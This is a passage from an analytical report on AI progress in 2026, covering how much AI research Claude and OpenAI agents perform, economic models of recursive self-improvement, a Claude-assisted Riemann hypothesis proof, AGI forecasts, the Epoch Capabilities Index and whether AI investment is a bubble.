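| OpenAI | An "automated research intern", September 2026 | Well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, done under human direction |

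Anthropic's leaders have also said 90% or more, but that includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% is the more careful number, and it may be slightly low, because the records miss some of Claude's work. It counts lines, not effort or value. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the company says this "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examined an earlier Anthropic risk report, cites the reviewers' own research on how badly calibrated such estimates tend to be.

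The 26% comes from an index that Anthropic published in September. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, which had rated over sixty research tasks from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). At level 3 the AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of work under close direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Claude led less than 1% of the work in February. By August, over 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, but none had reached level 5.

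According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records. It used its own models to make the ratings. The company acknowledged the risk in this and the lack of a standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026). The index also doesn't measure speed-up. If the 26% took no time and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Any larger gain would have to come from the work on which Claude only collaborates.

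OpenAI's "intern" claim is about a kind of task, so it is hard to compare with a percentage. In *Research acceleration*, the company wrote that "people still set our research priorities". Help Net Security reported that the agents had needed a person to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully.

Anthropic also tested research skills directly by having each new model speed up the code that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 managed about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview managed about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The test's starting code left a lot of room for improvement, so real training runs did not get 52 times faster.

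Anthropic tested models' judgement by taking 129 moments when its researchers had gone down an unhelpful path and asking the models what to do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how each session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. The 64% figure overstates how the model compares with researchers in general, because Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher chose badly. On 127 others, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

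### When does the loop sustain itself?

Most technologies help to improve themselves a little, as when engineers use computers to design computers. AI progress would keep accelerating with a fixed number of researchers and chips only if each gain in AI raised research output enough to produce another gain at least as large.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to put numbers on this condition. They are economists and researchers from METR and several universities, and they measured ability with Epoch AI's capabilities index. Their estimate has three steps:

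1. In past models, multiplying effective compute by about 2.7 has added about 6.5 points to the index. One more point therefore takes algorithms that are roughly 15% more efficient.
2. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while research effort has also roughly tripled. So 15% more research effort buys about 15% more efficiency.
3. The loop therefore sustains itself if one extra point makes research at least 15% more productive.

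To check the third step, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released when nobody had clearly shown that AI sped engineers up, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Taken at face value, the staff's estimate of a fourfold gain meant that productivity had risen about 9% per point. For a rise of 15% per point, researchers would have had to be roughly ten times as productive.

At 9%, each point gained leads to a little over half a point more, which leads to about a third of a point, and so on. These extra gains shrink toward zero and add up to about 1.3 points. In this simple model, the loop still more than doubles the pace that extra staff and chips would produce by themselves. METR's November estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before is therefore compatible with a loop whose gains would fade if the company stopped growing.

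The result depends heavily on uncertain inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year, not threefold, which would lower the threshold to about 7%, and the loop would already pass. Other corrections would make the loop less likely to pass. The fourfold figure is probably too high, and research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold, since OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute spent on running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the return on each point to be rising, so their answer of "not yet" could change soon.

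A loop could also start and then stall. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI reduced that process's compute to zero, training would only become twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making code run faster, and less with new model designs. Chips may also run short, because some algorithms help only in larger training runs and more AI researchers would increase demand for experiments. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) accounts for the delay before a better model speeds up research, and allows for problems getting harder as AI advances.

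In response to the argument about bottlenecks, Anthropic says that most AI progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude is now good at this. Even if Claude never learns to choose good research problems, people could spend all their time choosing them and leave the rest to Claude. But the company admits that human code review has already become a bottleneck, as He and colleagues also found at their software firm.

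### Research that agents could not finish

If AI were already speeding up AI research at a runaway pace, there should be evidence of it in the companies' own records. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document published with the model in September, found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. METR's later estimate was higher but too uncertain to contradict this.

The best test of AI agents on whole research projects is small. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. Two projects are too few to establish a failure rate, and the original authors may be hard on a rival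 answer to their own question. But the pattern matches Anthropic's tests, in which Claude is strong at carrying out experiments and weaker at deciding which ones are worth doing.

Anthropic's best counterexample is an April safety project on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. Claude agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours of work, using about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring method, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

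Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), interpreted OpenAI's results on its own research tasks as flat. OpenAI's later figures rose for tasks of several hours, and they support his interpretation only on the length of task that agents finish reliably.

### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The most striking claims of the autumn were in mathematics. A mathematical claim is unusually easy to check if someone writes the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step.

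| Claim | Announced | Status by early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow | OpenAI, September | Mathematicians say the proof appears correct but have not fully vetted it |
| 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model | OpenAI, 6 October | Many have Lean proofs; OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors |
| The Riemann hypothesis | Levent Alpöge with Claude, 20 November | Lean experts certified the proof on 21 November; prize undecided |
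| The generalised Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge with Claude, 20 November | Claimed in the same release; the certification was for the classical version |

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where the zeta function equals zero and implies very precise estimates of how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a four-page note and a Lean file instead of a conventional paper. A computer can confirm that each step follows, but people still have to check that the file states the right theorem and relies on no hidden assumptions. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools matched the theorem to the standard statement in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and that separate programs then validated the proof, which runs to about 17 million lines.

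James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields Medal winner, says nobody fully understands it yet. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, has not decided whether Alpöge can have the prize. Its rules require publication in a peer-reviewed journal and two years of scrutiny, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*.

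Alpöge wrote that he steered the work towards a promising approach and that Claude then "far outpaced" him near the end (quoted in International Business Times, *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?*, 2026). He admitted that he had not mastered all the mathematics involved. Brian Conrey, a leading specialist on the Riemann hypothesis, told AFP that he didn't think any human was about to find the proof.

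After this proof, it is hard to argue that language models can only recombine what people already know. The proof is weaker evidence for a self-sustaining loop of AI improvement, because proofs are the clearest example of work that a computer can check. Cunningham and colleagues had predicted in September that AI might solve long-standing mathematical puzzles while progress in messier fields stayed slow.

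The claim still added to the talk of self-improvement. At the time, Aschenbrenner was forecasting superintelligence for 2028, and Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for AI legislation. But Hindustan Times reported that Anthropic's newly listed shares fell after Alpöge's announcement.

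## Did forecasts and measured progress swing as much as the mood?

Forecasts swung less than the mood, and measured progress swung least. The broadest index of AI ability has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, through reports of a scaling wall, the GPT-5 launch and repeated falls in AI shares. The forecasts are harder to follow because each group of forecasters is predicting a different event.

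### What the forecasters are predicting

Metaculus is a website that combines its users' forecasts into one probability distribution. It has run two questions about AGI since 2020.

One Metaculus question asks when the first "weakly general" AI will appear. A single system has to pass a fairly easy Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person. It also has to score 90% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether it can use common sense to work out what pronouns refer to, do better than 75% of students on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American college-entrance exam, and learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge in under 100 hours of play. If a claim is disputed, the question's author and two AI experts vote on it.

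The other question, about the "first general AI system", has criteria that are much harder to meet. Its Turing test lasts two hours and includes images and audio, and the judges ask deliberately difficult questions, according to *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a mirror of the question on another forecasting site. According to Longterm Wiki, which copies and summarises other websites, the system also needs robotic skills and high scores on MMLU, a broad academic exam, and APPS, a set of programming problems.

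Most copies of the old forecasts are undated, but the number of people who have forecast on a question normally only rises, so it indicates the copies' order. The July 2026 figures come from Metaculus's own list of AGI questions.

| Question | Forecasters so far | Median | Middle half of the distribution | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weakly general AI | 1,516 | November 2027 | December 2025 to June 2032 | Metaculus |
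| Weakly general AI | 1,581 | October 2026 | September 2025 to May 2029 | Metaculus |
| Weakly general AI | 1,674 | April 2027 | January 2026 to June 2030 | Metaculus |
| Weakly general AI | About 1,700 | April 2028 | Not given | Longterm Wiki |
| Weakly general AI | About 1,800 (July 2026) | August 2028 | Not given | Metaculus |
| First general AI system | 1,421 | November 2031 | June 2027 to April 2042 | Metaculus |
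| First general AI system | 1,499 | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 | Metaculus |
| First general AI system | Not given (March 2026) | September 2032 | Not given | Longterm Wiki |
| First general AI system | About 1,900 (July 2026) | October 2032 | Not given | Metaculus |

Both medians moved earlier and then later again. Forecasts on the harder question were probably optimistic in early 2025, because an article that Longterm Wiki summarises gives a median of mid-2030 and treats o3 as a current model. By July 2026 both medians were at their latest dates in the table, although AI companies were by then claiming that AI did much of their own work. On this evidence, Metaculus forecasts may have become more optimistic along with the general mood in early 2025, but they didn't do so again in 2026.

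The later dates don't necessarily mean that forecasters thought AI was progressing more slowly. By 2026 models were solving mathematics far harder than the SAT. Much of the remaining doubt about weakly general AI may be over whether anyone will bother to demonstrate all four abilities in one system.

### Why the dates can't be averaged

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record on other forecasting questions). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median year for AGI of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

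Both dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Someone who held both median views would give AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, so her unconditional median would be later than 2050.

AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who publish at AI conferences. In its 2023 survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), respondents forecast that machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. In the next survey, the forecast was 2042. The 2023 respondents also forecast that every occupation could be fully automated by 2116, 69 years later than their answer to the similar-sounding question about tasks.

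Averaging 2028, 2032, 2042 and 2050 gives 2038, but nobody was forecasting an event for that year. Even forecasts on the same website can conflict. When 1,523 people had forecast on Metaculus's question about weakly general AI, the median was October 2027. The median on another question put superintelligence 42 months after that, around April 2031. But the median for the first general AI system was July 2032, so Metaculus's users seemed to expect superintelligence more than a year before general AI. Different people answer each question, and medians can't always be added this way, so individual forecasters may not have contradicted themselves.

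### How the Epoch index works

According to Epoch AI, the Epoch Capabilities Index links 41 benchmarks so that models from different periods can be compared. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Google DeepMind funded the paper and some DeepMind safety researchers helped write it, but Epoch controls the index.

The index treats each model as having one underlying ability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, which determines how sharply scores rise with ability:

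expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2. A model with an ability of 120 should score close to 0%, one at 150 should score 50%, one at 160 about 88%, and one at 170 about 98%. The benchmark therefore separates models near 150 well but is useless for comparing much weaker ones.

A computer finds the values of C, D and a that best match all the published scores at once. Two models that never took the same test can be compared as long as other models connect their tests. For example, the results of models that took both an old test and a new one show how much harder the new one is.

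The index's scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so Epoch AI writes that only differences between scores are meaningful. When the index launched, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon. At that ratio, 14 points a year would mean a doubling every 4.3 months, close to METR's recent figures. The match is reassuring but not independent confirmation, because both measures rely heavily on software tasks.

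The index also has the faults of its benchmarks. Developers can train for particular tests, and they report some of the scores themselves. Epoch runs some tests itself and uses independent leaderboards to limit the effect of selective reporting. It refits the statistical model behind the index as new results arrive, so old scores can change slightly.

### Progress sped up before the wall reports

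Epoch AI looked for a change in the rate at which the best scores rose, using models from December 2021 to December 2025. It fitted two connected straight lines, tried 5,000 possible meeting points, and found the best fit at 8 April 2024. The best scores rose by 8.3 points a year until that date and by 15.5 points a year afterward. The 90% interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, so it ends nearly three months before the stories about a scaling wall.

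I think April is probably a little early for the bend. Because the two lines had to meet, a jump in September 2024 would make the bend appear earlier than it was. Epoch's later report, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), compared eight kinds of curve by how well each predicted later results. The best predictor was a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with a one-off jump between them and growth two to three times as fast on the reasoning line. The first reasoning models came out in September 2024, still two months before the wall stories.

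Nobody could have seen this in November 2024, when only two reasoning models were available. But using those stories now as evidence that progress was slowing requires an explanation of why the index was speeding up.

The table shows the index alongside the mood and Kokotajlo's median forecasts. The trend is the straight line for reasoning models that Epoch fitted to record scores up to June 2026.

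| | Mid-Nov 2024 | Mid-April 2025 | Early Aug 2025 | Mid-Nov 2025 | Late April 2026 | Early Sept 2026 | Mid-Nov 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mood | Down: scaling wall | Up: AGI soon | Down: GPT-5 | Down: fear of a bubble | Up | Up: self-improvement | Up in claims, shares falling |
| Kokotajlo's median | Not given | 2028 (AGI) | Not given | Not given | Mid-2028, from late 2029 (automated coder) | End of 2028 (superhuman AI researcher) | 2027 (superhuman AI researcher) |
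| Best index score | 136.6 | 147.1 | 150.0 | 150.3 | 161.7 | 167 | 173 |
| Trend | 139.7 | 145.7 | 150.1 | 153.9 | 160.1 | 165.3 | 168.2 |

GPT-5's score was almost exactly on the trend line. The best score was furthest below the line in November 2024 and November 2025, when the mood was low. The record paused in autumn 2025, as it had a year earlier, when it did not change for three months until o1 beat it by six points. Both times the pessimists were right that the record had stopped rising, but they were seeing the wait between releases.

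A similar wait in 2026 did not set off another round of stories about a scaling wall. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June, still held the record at the end of August, and by then the trend was 2.5 points above its score. People were talking about AI improving itself, and they no longer took this kind of pause as a sign of failure.

Epoch AI fitted the trend line before the last two scores existed, so they are a fair test of it. Both are above the line, although 173 is within the 90% range of 164 to 174 that Epoch gives for a new record. Epoch moved the index to a new statistical model on 4 November, according to its *Our latest work*, so the final score may not be strictly comparable. Progress may have sped up again, but this isn't enough evidence to be sure.

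A forecaster who already expected 14 points a year had little reason to change her forecast dates in either direction. However, the Forecasting Research Institute found that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert on its panel was substantially underestimating progress. Experts like these should have changed their forecasts more than they did, even though the mood swung too much.

### Why the mood and the measurements part company

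GPT-5 beat the previous record on the index by 2.5 points, and Gemini 3 Pro later beat the standing record by 2.8. Many people took GPT-5 as a sign that progress had hit a wall, while Google's Vinyals used Gemini 3 to argue that there was no wall. GPT-5's gain was the fourth largest of the 12 new records between o1 and Claude Fable 5. It stood out because of its name and its faulty launch, neither of which affects the index.

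GPT-4, OpenAI's standard model in March 2023, scored 126.2, and the November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 129.4. Someone who had used only these standard models would have seen about three points of progress in 20 months, which feels like a wall. A month later, o1 scored 142.7. The slow progress of the standard models helps explain why the public believed the wall stories, but not where the stories came from, because the sources were insiders with access to unreleased models. It does even less to explain the anger at GPT-5, since people switching from GPT-4o had the most to gain.

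Paying users can miss progress too. In November 2026, Zvi wrote in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic's newest model would be no better than the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 for most household uses. The newer model's advantage appears on long or difficult tasks, which most people rarely have.

In November 2024, insiders judged Orion against their own hopes, and outsiders couldn't compare it with the trend because its results were secret. When it was released as GPT-4.5, it scored two points above the trend for models without reasoning, which put it about four months ahead.

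Secrecy can also hide progress. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had about doubled. According to Globaia, that estimate is higher than Anthropic's own mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models. Outsiders will see some of those models later or not at all.

The size of a new model's gain depends on which earlier model it is compared with. When Claude Fable 5 came out, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reported a 5.7% gain over Claude Opus 4.8, for double the price, on a different index from Epoch's. On Epoch's index, Fable 5 gained 4.8 points over Opus 4.8, or about four months of progress at the usual rate, but only 0.8 points over the previous record-holder, GPT-5.5 Pro. All three figures are correct. The headline is useful to a company choosing a model to buy, but it is little help in judging the pace of progress.

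Sellers gain money or reputation from excitement about AI, critics gain from disappointment, and investors can bet either way. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* described the November 2026 models as just what Anthropic wanted before its share listing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has used Epoch's graph in a talk to argue that AI will improve much faster than people expect. The graph is sound, but his conclusion is a forecast that suits his company's interests.

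People's interests don't explain the swings well, because those interests hardly change. Altman had as much reason to promote OpenAI in August 2025 as in January, and Marcus was as critical of o3 as of GPT-5. But the public changed which of them it was more inclined to believe. Interests probably made each swing larger once it had begun.

### Where the sceptics were right

Models without reasoning training improved by only about six points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. A sceptic who said in 2024 that bigger pre-trained models were no longer enough to keep progress fast was right about those models.

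The acceleration may also be narrower than the index suggests. Epoch's April report tested four measures and found that three had sped up, all of them heavy on programming and mathematics. The fourth, WeirdML, asks models to solve unusual machine-learning problems in code, with five attempts and no outside tools. Progress on it followed a straight line. Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. But steady progress on WeirdML is what one would expect if reasoning training mainly helps with work that is easy to check.

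In November 2026 Epoch tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on its index, on tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of an employee. Karpathy had complained a year earlier that models couldn't do a whole job, and the index can rise steadily while that remains true.

The pace might not last either. Popst, commenting on the Alignment Forum, suspects it is a temporary effect of scaling up new methods from a low base. He also points out that the index accelerated at least 18 months before AI coding tools were helping researchers much, so AI improving itself can't have caused the acceleration. The index hasn't slowed so far, and the November score is evidence against a slowdown.

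## Is AI investment a bubble?

In mid-November 2026 the best score on Epoch AI's index was above its trend line, and AI shares were falling fast. Both can happen at once because better models don't guarantee that anyone will earn back the money spent on building them.

A bubble is a rise in prices or investment that later earnings can't justify, and that continues because buyers expect someone else to pay more. The earnings part is easy to test by checking whether an investment brings in the revenue it needs by a certain date. Buyers' motives are harder to check, but buyers sometimes reveal them. Newcomer reported that in a poll at an AI industry summit in November 2026, 80% of respondents thought AI was in a bubble that would probably deflate in 2027 or later. Almost everyone there was still optimistic about Anthropic's coming share sale.

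A fall in share prices doesn't settle the matter, since shares also fall when interest rates rise or a chief executive resigns. People who call AI a bubble can also mean quite different things:

- AI doesn't work, so customers will stop paying for it.
- AI works, but companies have spent more on chips and data centres than customers will ever pay back.
- AI works and will pay, but the profits will go to companies other than the ones whose shares investors bought.

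If AI doesn't work, revenue should eventually fall. If companies have overspent, revenue can keep growing but won't catch up with costs. If the profits are going elsewhere, revenue can grow quickly while prices and profit margins fall.

### What companies spend and what they earn

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta do most of the spending. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) gives their capital expenditure, or capex, for 2025 and their plans after the first quarter of 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) gives the figures to October. OpenAI's run rate comes from an Axios report based on unnamed sources, and Anthropic's comes from its prospectus, as quoted in *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever* (HeadTopics). *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (Mint, 2026) gives the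 revenue Anthropic has booked. The 2030 forecast is from the consultancy Bain & Co., as reported in *Why fears of a trillion-dollar AI bubble are growing* (The Spokesman-Review).

| Item | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Four-company capex, 2025 | About $410 billion |
| Four-company capex planned for 2026, after first-quarter results | About $725 billion |
| The same plan in October | $720 billion to $740 billion |
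| Capex in the first nine months of 2026 | Over $515 billion |
| OpenAI's run rate, late September 2026 | Near $70 billion |
| Anthropic's run rate, 31 October 2026 | $81 billion |
| Anthropic's booked revenue, January to September 2026 | $33.2 billion |
| Yearly revenue that AI companies need by 2030 (Bain) | $2 trillion |

OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning at a rate of about $150 billion a year by the autumn, roughly a fifth of the four companies' planned capex. This comparison overstates the gap because a data centre earns money for years, the four companies also sell their own AI services, and some of the capex isn't for AI. For example, Amazon's cloud division accounted for only $51.1 billion of Amazon's $78.7 billion of capex in the third quarter.

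Run rates understate the gap, because a fast-growing company books much less revenue in a year than its latest run rate. Anthropic booked $4.6 billion in 2025. If it kept up October's pace through December, it would book about $53 billion in 2026, a third less than its run rate.

Bain expected AI companies to fall $800 billion short of the $2 trillion. To reach the full amount by the end of 2030, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to multiply their combined run rate by about 13, or grow about 90% a year for four years. This overstates the growth they need, since other companies will earn some of the $2 trillion. But Bain made its estimate in September 2025, before the large increase in spending, so the revenue required may now be higher.

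Anthropic's revenue is growing much faster than 90% a year, but its growth is slowing. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. At 47% a quarter, revenue still doubles in less than six months. But price cuts and discounts on new models cost the company about $600 million in the third quarter, and it went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million.

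Most of the $104 billion net loss that Anthropic reported for the nine months came from notes that investors can convert into shares. The notes became more valuable as the company did, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss. The loss is therefore less worrying than the $895 billion that Anthropic has committed to spend, nearly all of it on computing. That commitment equals 11 years of revenue at October's pace, and about $70 billion of it falls due within 12 months, according to *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (Ortutay, 2026).

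The four large companies used to pay for their data centres out of profits, but they are running out of spare cash. Fitzgerald calculates that their combined free cash flow, the cash left after capex, fell from $209 billion a year earlier to $62 billion over the past year. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares and that Meta is considering raising $95 billion. If the spending turns out to be a mistake, lenders and new shareholders will bear more of the loss than they would have a year ago.

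### How long does a chip keep its value?

The cost of the build-out also depends on how long the chips last. A company spreads the price of a server over its expected life, rather than charging it all against profit in the year of purchase. Alphabet told investors that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years. The rest went on data centres, which last between seven and 40 years.

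Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, argued in November 2025 that large technology companies were spreading the cost of their chips over too many years. Nvidia releases better chips every two or three years, and in his view the old ones lose their value about as quickly.

If 65% of a $725 billion budget goes to servers and networking, that equipment costs about $470 billion. Depreciation is $79 billion a year if the equipment is written off over six years, and $157 billion a year if it is written off over three. The extra $79 billion a year, from a single year's purchases, is more than OpenAI's reported run rate.

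Today's prices for computing power support the longer estimate of chips' useful life. Anthropic blamed its operating loss mainly on computing power bought under short-term commitments, which "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under multi-year deals. Dan Ives, an analyst long optimistic about technology shares, said that a chip ordered now probably won't arrive until the end of 2028, according to Asianet Newsable's *Dan Ives Calls AI Sell-Off One Of The Most ‘Disconnected’*. When computing power is this scarce, even old chips earn money. But the shortage could end within six years if many new data centres open at once, or if models need much less hardware.

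### Money that goes in a circle

Circular financing, in which a supplier gives money to a customer who spends it on the supplier's products, makes it harder to tell how much demand there is. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, seven technology companies agreed to buy $26 billion of its shares in a separate sale at the same price as the public, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). Google and Nvidia each took $10 billion. The others were AMD, Microsoft, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC, which all sell computing power, chips or chip components.

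Google's $10 billion shows how the circle works:

1. Google pays Anthropic $10 billion for about 120 million shares, partly fulfilling an earlier agreement to fund the company.
2. Anthropic now has more cash for its running costs, of which computing is the largest.
3. Anthropic has already committed to buying computing power from Google, among other suppliers, as Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports.
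4. Google counts Anthropic's payments as cloud revenue. Its cloud revenue doubled to $30.7 billion in the third quarter, which Google can use to justify building more data centres.

Google ends up with shares and Anthropic with computing power. Both companies' growth looks better, though nobody outside the deal has yet paid for anything. The deal can still make sense, just as a carmaker can sensibly lend people money to buy its cars, as long as the customers can eventually pay from their own earnings.

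Anthropic seems able to do that for now. The $26 billion would cover a little over a third of the computing bill due in the next 12 months, and its customers were paying at a rate of $81 billion a year in October. But some of those customers are start-ups spending investors' money, so part of the $81 billion may also depend on the boom continuing.

The circle also concentrates risk. If Anthropic's growth stalled, Google would lose both cloud revenue and the value of its shares in Anthropic. According to figures from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, more than half of the investment in AI companies comes from other AI companies (cited in Katie Martin, *Is the AI stock bubble finally bursting?*, Financial Times). AFP (2026) reported that the European Central Bank has warned that these links make AI-related debt even harder for outsiders to understand.

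Earlier deals had raised the same concern. In September 2025 Nvidia announced that it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI's data centres, which would be full of the kind of chips Nvidia sells. It also agreed to buy any computing capacity that CoreWeave, one of its customers, couldn't sell. CoreWeave borrows money to fill data centres with Nvidia chips and rents them out.

### From Altman's remark to the summer of 2026

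Altman said in August 2025 that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI, but that AI was also the most important thing to happen in a very long time. He was arguing that a useful technology can attract too much money. Much of the worry that month was the cruder one that AI didn't work at all. The MIT claim that 95% of organisations got no return from AI rattled investors because it suggested this.

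The Bain forecast and the Nvidia deal with OpenAI came in the autumn, along with large loans for data centres, including $26 billion for a Meta site in Louisiana. The hedge-fund manager David Einhorn saw a reasonable chance of "a tremendous amount of capital destruction". Technology shares fell sharply in early November 2025 and again in December, as Wall Street chief executives warned of a correction (usually a fall of at least 10% from a recent high).

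The first big fall in share prices in 2026 had the opposite cause, a fear that AI worked too well. Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent that works with the files on a person's computer, and later added tools for legal work, sales and marketing. Investors sold shares in software companies because they feared that agents would take over the work those companies' products did and that the profits would go to someone else. In March, Google published TurboQuant, a method that lets models run with far less memory, and shares in memory-chip makers fell too. The Nasdaq Composite, an index heavy with technology shares, was in a correction by the end of the quarter, according to Investing News Network (2026).

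It was back at record highs by May, and chip shares had their best quarter ever. David Cahn, a venture capitalist who has backed AI companies since 2018, recalls in *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage* (2026) that people at dinner parties in June boasted about having bought memory-chip shares early. He thinks each buyer was relying on the next one to push the price up, which matches the second half of the definition of a bubble.

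The rise ended quickly. In June the chip designer Broadcom repeated its forecast for AI revenue instead of raising it, and chip shares dropped sharply. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a cheaper model that reminded investors of DeepSeek's model from early 2025. If good models become cheap to run, AI companies may need fewer chips. Memory-chip shares fell hardest, and Aschenbrenner's fund fell with them. SpaceX, which had merged with Musk's AI company, listed its shares in June, and they were down about 35% a month later.

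In September, Amodei called on the industry to slow AI development, and other AI company leaders agreed. AI and chip shares fell around the world because investors feared that a slower pace would mean lower spending. Chip shares recovered in about a week, helped by the success of Meta's new assistant, Muse. The fall and quick recovery suggest that investors took the proposal seriously at first but soon stopped expecting it to happen.

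### The rout of October and November

The Nasdaq, the S&P 500 and Nvidia all reached record highs on 6 October 2026. The next two months brought the sharpest swings of the year.

| Date | What happened | Share prices | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-October | A chart of the rising interest rates on CoreWeave's bonds spreads on social media | AI shares fall worldwide | Investing News Network |
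| 29 October | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft report results | The four lose $900 billion in market value | Business Standard |
| 5 November | Investors absorb the American midterm elections | Nasdaq falls 5%; Micron falls 17% and Sandisk 22% | Martin |
| 19 November | Anthropic's shares, sold to investors at $83, begin trading | They open at $111.50 and close at $97 | Observer |
| 20 November | The sell-off continues | Nasdaq falls 5.28%, losing all its gains for the year | AFP |
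| 23 November | Nvidia's board reinstates Jensen Huang | Nvidia and other technology shares jump | Investing News Network |

Rising borrowing costs set off the rout. The Federal Reserve had raised interest rates for the first time since 2023, and long-term government borrowing costs were the highest since 2002. Higher rates hurt companies that borrow to build data centres the most, and CoreWeave borrows heavily. By 5 November its shares had fallen 70% from their May peak.

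The October results hurt shares even though cloud revenue rose 103% at Google and 39% at Amazon. Both companies spent so much that their cash flow was negative. Google also reported that growth in its search revenue had slowed to 12%, from 17% the previous quarter, as people used its AI summaries instead of clicking through pages of links. Some of Google's AI profits may be coming at the expense of its search business.

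Then, in the midterm elections on 3 November, several states asked voters whether to delay or restrict new data centres, and Martin writes that voters opposed the technology companies almost every time. Shares rose for a day on hopes that the Democrats' victories would end the war in Iran sooner, then fell. A strategist at Citadel Securities noted that some projects can move to friendlier states. Finding new sites and power takes time, though, and the owners pay interest while they wait. Ives thinks the danger is overstated because roughly 75% of projects already have permits.

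Then Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in the second week of November over extramarital affairs, one of them with an alleged Chinese spy. He has since said that he doesn't believe she was a spy or that he gave her sensitive information. Nvidia's shares had nearly halved from their October record before the board brought him back, after President Trump intervened, according to thezvi's *AI #196*. None of this had anything to do with whether AI was worth the money, but Nvidia is so large that its troubles pulled down the whole market.

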